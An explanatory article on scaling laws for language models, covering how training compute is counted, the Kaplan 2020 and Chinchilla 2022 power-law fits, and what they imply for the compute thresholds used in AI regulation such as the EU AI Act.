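# Scaling laws for language models and the scientific case for compute thresholds

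## Training compute, loss and power laws explained

Scaling laws for language models are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers published the first such curves for modern language models in 2020, and developers use them to plan large training runs based on the results of small ones. Lawmakers later adopted compute thresholds, which trigger regulation when the total computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The rationale for these thresholds is that more computation makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

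### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at every position in a text they output 50,257 probabilities that add up to one.

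The model turns text into probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is N. Developers start them at random values, run text through the model, and after each batch shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next tokens more probable. The number of tokens the model processes during this training is D.

The score for a single prediction, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 nats, one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would score 10.8.

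The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average of this score over a large body of text that the model did not train on. A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of minus the loss converts it back into a probability, so a loss of 3 nats corresponds to about 5% and a loss of 2 nats to about 13.5%. This probability is a geometric average, so tokens to which the model gave a very low probability pull it down sharply. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.01 has an average loss of 2.65 nats, which corresponds to about 7%, whereas the plain average of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

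Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many names could follow "Her name was", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose.

### Counting operations

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Here, FLOP always refers to a total number of operations. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, and the two are often confused.

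Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns 1,000 incoming numbers into 1,000 outgoing ones has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by the matching parameter and adds up the products. Each parameter is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which is one run through the whole model, takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, because chip specifications usually do so.

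Training also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss to find how to change the parameters. At each layer, the computer does two calculations. The first finds how the loss would change with the layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment. The second finds how the loss would change with the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the preceding layer. Each is a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token.

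Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute, checked this two-to-one ratio with a profiler, a program that counts the operations a computer performs. They found a ratio close to two to one for deep networks with large batches, though they warn that their profiler miscounted some operations. The ratio is one to one for the first layer of a network, since there is no earlier layer to pass anything back to. It can approach three to one with very small batches, because the parameter update becomes noticeable. Batches in language modelling are large enough to make the update negligible. Adam, a common update rule, takes about 18 operations per parameter per update by Epoch AI's count. Kaplan and colleagues mostly ran 524,288 tokens through the model between updates, which at 6 operations per parameter per token is over 3 million operations per parameter.

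Adding the two passes together gives the rule that the rest of the subject relies on, where C is training compute in FLOP:

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, gives the same split in its guide *Transformer Math 101* (2023). For GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

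*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which is calculated from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 10 years to complete that many, about 317 years for 10^25 and about 3,170 years for 10^26.

The figures 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations recur in AI law. The table compares them with the training compute of models listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and with two projections from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which used several methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget.

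| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies at or near it | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 × 10^20 | The smallest version of GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 1/1,400 |
| 10^23 | A 69-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA (1.2 × 10^23) | 1/3 |
| 3.14 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 1 |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | Google's PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8 |
| 10^25 | Projection: 280 billion parameters, 7.1 trillion tokens (1.18 × 10^25) | 32 |
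| 10^26 | Projection: 1 trillion parameters, 26.5 trillion tokens (1.59 × 10^26) | 318 |

Because training compute depends on the product of N and D, models of very different sizes can use the same amount. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Qwen3-8B's training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times GPT-3's, although Qwen3-8B is less than a twentieth of the size.

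The rule is an approximation, and its largest omission is part of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. The comparisons between tokens use no parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of omitted compute to counted compute is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model carries for each token. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, the ratio is 5%. With a context of 100,000 tokens at the same width, the omitted part of attention would take about five times as much compute as everything else.

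Mixture-of-experts models raise a different difficulty because they send each token through only some of their parameters. *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters as N. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model well above the European threshold.

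The factor of 6 can also change. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. EleutherAI notes that this can add up to one more forward pass, so the chips may perform as many as 8ND operations in a run for which the formula still gives 6ND. The factor is also different for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training adjusts it according to their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 8 operations per parameter for each token of the attempts, because the model has to generate the text before training on it, and more if the method also runs a separate reference model.

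### Power laws and their exponents

A power law connects two quantities through a fixed exponent. For loss L and compute C it reads:

L = A × C^(−α)

The constant A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. A power law differs from other curves because multiplying the compute by a given factor changes the loss by a fixed percentage, wherever one starts. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the loss by the same percentage as going from 10^24 to 10^25, although the second step takes ten thousand times as much compute.

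Taking logarithms of both sides shows why such curves appear as straight lines in the literature:

log L = log A − α log C

This is the equation of a straight line in log C and log L, with slope −α. The points from a set of training runs therefore fall on a line when plotted on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Researchers can fit the line to small runs and extend it to estimate the loss of a larger one.

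The unpredictability of text complicates this. If no model can get below some loss L∞, the natural formula is a power law plus a constant floor:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

In an invented example, the floor is 1.5 nats, and the part of the loss above it starts at 1 nat and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which means an exponent of about 0.3. Four runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, then have losses of 2.5, 2.0, 1.75 and 1.625 nats. On log-log axes, these points curve and flatten towards 1.5. Subtracting the floor leaves 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which fall on a straight line. A researcher who had only the first two losses and assumed there was no floor would extend a straight line through them and predict 1.6 for the third run and 1.28 for the fourth, which is below the floor and so impossible for any model to achieve.

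Nobody knows the floor in advance, so researchers have to estimate it along with the other parameters of the fit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that an error in the floor can distort the estimated exponent, and advises testing a fit on larger runs that were not used to produce it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no floor. They saw no sign that their models were approaching one, but accepted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

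### What a small exponent costs

For compute spent in the best proportions, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050. That is small. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. Starting from a loss of 3 nats, which is a convenient round number and not a measurement, the formula gives:

| Compute | Loss (nats) | Equivalent probability of the true next token |
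|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| × 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| × 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| × 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |
| × 1,000,000 (roughly) | 1.50 | 22.3% |

With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times the compute, and halving it takes 2^20 times, a little over a million. Going from GPT-3's training compute to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a 32-fold increase, which lowers the loss by 16% on this curve. These results are very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.10, halving the loss would take about a thousand times the compute.

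The gains may still be important. A nat is a unit of prediction error, so the table doesn't show whether a model at 2.38 nats can write a working program when a model at 2.67 cannot.

### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers had plotted error against the amount of training data long before anyone plotted it against compute. Theoretical work from the late 1980s and 1990s predicted power laws, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained systems on parts of a billion-word corpus to choose between easily confused words, and found what looks like a power law. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several more cases from 2015 to 2018.

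In the broadest of these early studies, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. For each task, they shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They searched for the model size that did best on each portion and measured its error on data held back from training.

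Power laws appeared in all four areas, but with exponents far below the theoretical ones, mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent was 0.066 for word-level language models and 0.35 for image classification. On a pure power law, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data for the language models and about seven times as much for image classification. Because exponents vary this much between tasks, they have to be measured separately for each one.

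Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs and training methods moved the line down without making it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of language model had almost the same exponent. A better method therefore needed less data to reach a given loss, but adding more data reduced its loss at the same rate.

The straight line fit only the middle of the range. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, which gives a loss of 6.9 nats. Hestness and colleagues expected the loss to reach a floor at the other end of the range, but they saw this only on toy problems. Their largest language models at first had losses above the line, and more careful tuning brought them back to it or close to it. Such a power law describes well-tuned models, and a badly managed training run can use the same resources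 and get a worse result.

### From compute to risk

A compute threshold relies on the expectation that more training compute will lower loss, that lower loss will bring more capability, and that more capability will bring more risk.

Scaling laws directly address only the relationship between compute and loss. Zhao describes them as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, in which the architecture, data mix, training method and way of splitting text into tokens stay comparable from run to run. A legal threshold applies one number to all developers, even though they differ in all of these respects.

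Predicting capability from loss is harder. Loss is an average over every token in a text, most of them unremarkable, whereas a regulator wants to know about particular abilities, such as finding a flaw in software. Zhao points out that loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark jumps. Loss curves don't cover the step from capability to risk. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it, and C = 6ND includes neither.

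## 2020: the first scaling laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published their scaling laws in January 2020. Hestness and colleagues had already found power laws for the amount of training data. Kaplan's team added laws for model size and compute, and used them to derive a rule for how large a model to build with a given amount of compute.

### The experiments

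The models were Transformers, an architecture that relies on attention, and had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. It contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million for testing. Some models trained on all the remaining text and others on samples as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run of 250,000 updates took a model through the full dataset nearly six times. The team evaluated all the models by their loss on the held-back text.

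The parameter counts leave out embeddings, which are mainly a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a small model, this table has more parameters than the rest of the model combined. For example, a model with two layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million parameters in the table and about 390,000 outside it. When Kaplan and colleagues counted all the parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on separate curves, but these merged into one when the embeddings were left out.

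### The three laws

Each law describes how loss falls when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For model size, the team trained models on the full dataset until further training barely helped. For data, they trained one design on samples of different sizes and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the model that reached the lowest loss at each level of spending. The fits were:

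L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

Here C is in FLOP, converted from the study's petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). The exponents are the main result. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them.

| Resource | Exponent | Range of the fit | Fall in loss from doubling | Fall in loss from a tenfold rise |
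|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Six orders of magnitude | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | Over two orders of magnitude | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 3% | 11% |

The data law has by far the narrowest support. The compute law also needs a qualification, because its exponent was adjusted for batch size. Large batches let many chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch adds little to each update and wastes compute. Most of the runs used the same batch size, which was not the most efficient for all of them. The raw data gave an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches. This lowered the exponent to 0.050, and they recommended the adjusted law for predictions.

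### Model size and data together

A single formula combines the laws for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

With unlimited data, the term D_c / D vanishes and the formula reduces to the law for parameters. With an unlimited model, the other term vanishes and the law for data remains. Fitting all four constants at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. Putting some sizes from within the tested range into the formula gives these losses, in nats:

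| | 220 million tokens | 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.28 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion parameters | 3.22 | 2.37 |

With plenty of text, a tenfold larger model lowers the loss by 0.40 nats. With a hundredth of the text, the same enlargement lowers it by only 0.06, because the model overfits, learning the peculiarities of its small sample instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. Zhao calls such a model data-limited, and calls a model capacity-limited if it is too small for its data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and data to the exposure time, since a larger aperture or a longer exposure can each bring out finer detail.

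The formula implies that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. It fit the results well except on the smallest dataset, which the model had seen in full after 40 updates. Kaplan and colleagues defended the formula mainly on the basis of this fit. Its form also rests partly on an argument they called speculative, that overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D.

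### The shape of the model and the source of the text

A developer can reach the same number of parameters with many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent, except in models with a single layer or extreme proportions. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

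This result means that anyone predicting loss from a count of operations can mostly ignore the layout of the network, provided it is a variation on the Transformer. The team also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. These did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where the model has more context to use.

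The team also took models trained only on WebText2 and tested them on books, Wikipedia and a broad sample of the web. The loss on this other text fell along with the loss on WebText2, with almost the same exponent and a roughly constant gap between them. The gap didn't depend on how long a model had trained or how many layers it had. A developer could therefore expect progress on one body of text to carry over to others.

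The constant penalty does not hold for every kind of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP across areas of knowledge and varieties of English. It found that as compute increases, some gaps close and others persist or widen. Average loss can therefore improve steadily while a model's relative weakness on one kind of text gets worse.

### How to divide a compute budget

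Because training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula to the learning curves, which show how loss falls during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The part with N is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely, and the part with S is the loss that further training would remove. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model shrinks the part with N but leaves fewer updates, so the part with S grows. The total is lowest where these effects cancel, which happens when the part with S is about a tenth of the part with N. The best use of compute is therefore to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

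Researchers at the time usually trained models until the loss was much closer to that final level. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that 2% above it was typical, and calculated that their method would reach the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times larger for about an eighth as many updates.

The same calculation shows how the best model size grows with the budget. At the best split, the total loss is always about 1.1 times the part with N, so it falls with N at the exponent in the law for parameters. The learning-curve formula predicts that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.054. For both to hold, N must grow as C^(0.054/0.076), or C^0.71. The team also read the best model sizes directly from their runs and got a similar answer:

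N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The exponents add up to one because compute is proportional to N times D. For a tenfold increase in compute, the rule gives:

- 10^0.73, or about 5.4 times as many parameters
- 10^0.27, or about 1.9 times as many tokens
- a loss multiplied by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is about 11% lower

Nearly all the additional text goes into larger batches, which grow 1.7-fold, while the number of training steps rises by only 7%. A developer with enough chips to handle the larger batches could therefore train the larger model in only slightly more steps. Under this rule, a millionfold increase in compute means about 24,000 times as many parameters but only 42 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

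The evidence for this split was weaker than the evidence that loss falls with compute. Dividing the directly measured compute exponent, 0.050, by 0.076 gives 0.66 instead of 0.71 or 0.73, and over many orders of magnitude of compute, small differences in this exponent produce large differences in the predicted model size. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size also needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so individual runs are weak evidence of the best size. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* replaced the rule with one that gives data a much larger share.

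### Where the authors expected the laws to fail

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the scaling laws, and they wrote in an appendix of caveats that this made it difficult to know when to trust the laws. They were not confident in their estimates of the critical batch size far outside the tested range. They had not tried different ways of limiting overfitting, which might have changed the results on small datasets. They might also have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling. In particular, under the allocation rule, training stops early, and short runs may benefit from higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update), but they had not tested higher rates in such runs.

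The laws also contradict each other at large scale. The data law gives the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows, however large the model. If the amount of text grows with compute only as C^0.27, this limit falls roughly as C^(−0.03), more slowly than the C^(−0.050) that the compute law predicts for the loss. On log-log axes, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a loss below the data law's limit, so at least one of the laws has to be wrong.

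Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At that point, the model would have about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 training tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and expected the laws to break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing might be the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the floor.

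The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 12 times the central estimate and slightly above the top of the range. The 2020 fits therefore cannot support a prediction of loss at the threshold without evidence from larger runs.

### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the pattern held outside language. They trained Transformers to predict images one colour value at a time and to predict compressed video piece by piece. They also trained models on pairs of images and captions and on computer-generated mathematics problems. A power law plus a constant floor described the results in these areas. Later studies of language models adopted the same form because it fits better than a pure power law, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes.

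| Type of data | Floor (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Not identifiable | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Where the loss has a floor, the compute exponent describes only the loss above it, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the one for language. Henighan and colleagues were surprised that the best model size grew at nearly the same rate for such different data (final column). This seemed to confirm the allocation rule, although the experiments used much of the same method as the earlier ones and could have had the same errors.

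Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the unpredictability of the data, and the loss above it as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of a floor of 602. The mathematics problems have definite answers, so unpredictability can't explain their floor. The floor in the table comes from problems harder than those in training, on which Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain even if a model mastered its training problems.

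The mathematics experiments also tested whether larger models are better at solving problems harder than those they were trained on. Henighan and colleagues found that larger models did better on these problems, but that models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well. Size therefore helped only by lowering the training loss.

The contradiction between the data and compute laws appeared again in the image models. Changing the exponent for the best model size by 5% greatly shifted the point where the two laws cross. Henighan and colleagues suggested that larger models learn more efficiently from each token until they reach the limit set by the data. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data law, and they thought the best balance between model size and data might change.

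### GPT-3 as a test of the prediction

OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to find out whether the trend would continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, along with some much smaller ones for comparison. The power law in compute held for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. The fitted exponent was 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050.

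This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because Kaplan and colleagues had published the law before the GPT-3 results appeared. GPT-3's training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, was also within the range where they thought the laws might break down. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the same company ran the test with several of the same researchers and nearly the same architecture. The result shows only that one developer could predict the loss of its own next model.

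GPT-3 was a weaker test of the allocation rule. OpenAI followed the rule's general direction by training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. But it trained all eight models on the same number of tokens, so comparing them could not show whether a different split between model size and data would have worked better. Kaplan and colleagues' fit implies that the best model for GPT-3's compute budget would have been even larger, with more than 300 billion parameters.

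### From lower loss to claims about intelligence

The 2020 language measurements cover only loss on text similar to the training text, for models ranging from tiny ones up to GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep performing better, but left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. They compared the problem to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies produced it.

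Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify images, and found that larger models kept making fewer errors even after the loss on predicting images had nearly levelled off. From this and similar results they argued that lower loss brings practical capabilities, and suggested that many abilities might appear gradually as models grow. The experiment supports their argument for image classification. It also shows that a small drop in loss can matter a great deal for a task, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to its practical importance.

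Other readers drew broad conclusions from GPT-3. *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, explains why. Predicting text draws on knowledge of almost every subject, so a single score seemed to measure general intellectual competence. Researchers had also long suspected that prediction and compression were central to intelligence. GPT-3's writing was visibly better than GPT-2's, which made the falling loss look like growing understanding. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected models to keep getting better at learning new tasks from a few examples as they grew larger.

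GPT-3's results on individual tasks were more uneven than its loss curve. Given a few examples, it correctly supplied the last word of 86.4% of the passages in one test, over 18 percentage points better than the previous record. Yet it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers expected that scaling up prediction alone would reach limits, partly because the loss weights all tokens equally, and that going further would require other methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on images.

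## 2022: Chinchilla and the corrected balance of model size and data

Kaplan's rule that extra compute should go mostly into larger models lasted two years. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. It estimated that the largest models of the time were several times too big for the compute used to train them. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

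The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The team estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways, which are not fully independent because they share some runs.

### Three estimates of the best split

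For the training-curve method (Approach 1 in the paper), the team trained models in a range of sizes up to about 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, varying how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fell to a tenth of its peak. The slowest decline took 16 times as many tokens as the fastest. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens processed by that point. Power laws fitted to these points gave exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

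The fixed-budget method (Approach 2) used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, each on enough tokens to use up the budget. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the final losses form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took the model size at its lowest point, and fitted power laws in compute to the nine results. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. The same procedure gave parameter exponents of 0.50 on a collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

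The formula method (Approach 3) fits a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor, the term with A is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with B is the extra loss from its limited training. To find the five constants, the team minimised the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using an error measure that gives little weight to outliers. A search of this kind can settle on a poor solution, so they ran it from many starting values and kept the best result. The grid of starting values, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes in a study of how scaling laws are estimated, has 4,500 points. The published result was:

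L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

### Deriving the optimum

Under C = 6ND, choosing the number of parameters also fixes the number of tokens, because D = C / (6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N / C)^β

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and replacing C / (6N) with D again gives a simpler condition:

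α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

Making the model 1% larger removes about α percent of the size term, and the matching 1% cut in tokens adds about β percent to the data term. At the best split these changes cancel. Solving for N and D gives:

N_opt = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D_opt = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

The exponents therefore depend only on α and β. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute. Here β is somewhat smaller, so the data term shrinks more slowly as tokens increase than the parameter term does as parameters increase, and tokens should grow slightly faster than parameters.

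| Estimate | Parameter exponent | 10th to 90th percentile | Token exponent | Tokens for a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.50 | 21.2 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.51 | 26.5 trillion |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.54 | 94.1 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | | 0.27 | |

With exponents of 0.5, ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, the factors were 5.4 and 1.9. Small differences between exponents matter at large scale, as the final column shows, where the formula's estimate of the text needed is more than four times the estimate from the training curves.

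Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the old and new rules at 10^21 FLOP by training one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The larger test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher had about one. The published formula gives these losses:

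| | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Making Gopher larger would have lowered its loss only slightly, because nearly all of its loss above the irreducible minimum came from a shortage of training data. Chinchilla had slightly more loss from its smaller size but much less from a shortage of data.

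The team treated the two models as having the same compute budget, but the 6ND rule gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.88 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, 17% more. The difference barely affects the predicted loss. With Gopher's compute, a 70-billion-parameter model would train on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the formula still gives 1.94 nats.

The measured results agreed with the prediction. On the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 of the subsets compared. The reduction ranged from about 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on older books, with a median of about 4%. Chinchilla had seen over four times as much text, however, so it may have come across more of the test passages during training. For this reason, the team gave more weight to tests of knowledge and reasoning:

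| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its overall score exceeded the 63.4% that professional-level forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023. Because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needs about a quarter of the compute to process each token once trained. Later developers extended this advantage by training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

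The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla's training differed in other ways. It used a newer update rule, AdamW, divided text into tokens slightly differently, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters. In smaller experiments, the team found that AdamW lowered the loss by itself, so some of Chinchilla's lead must have come from these changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

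Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but the two models received nearly the same toxicity scores. An automatic classifier scored 25,000 passages that each model generated without a prompt, and the means were 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla.

### Why the 2020 rule favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used the same long learning-rate schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than they would have been in a run planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team showed that a badly timed schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

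Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause in how Kaplan's team had counted parameters. The 2020 study left out the embedding table, whereas Hoffmann's team included it. For the models in the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song found that the total follows this relationship closely, where n is the number of parameters outside the embeddings:

N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

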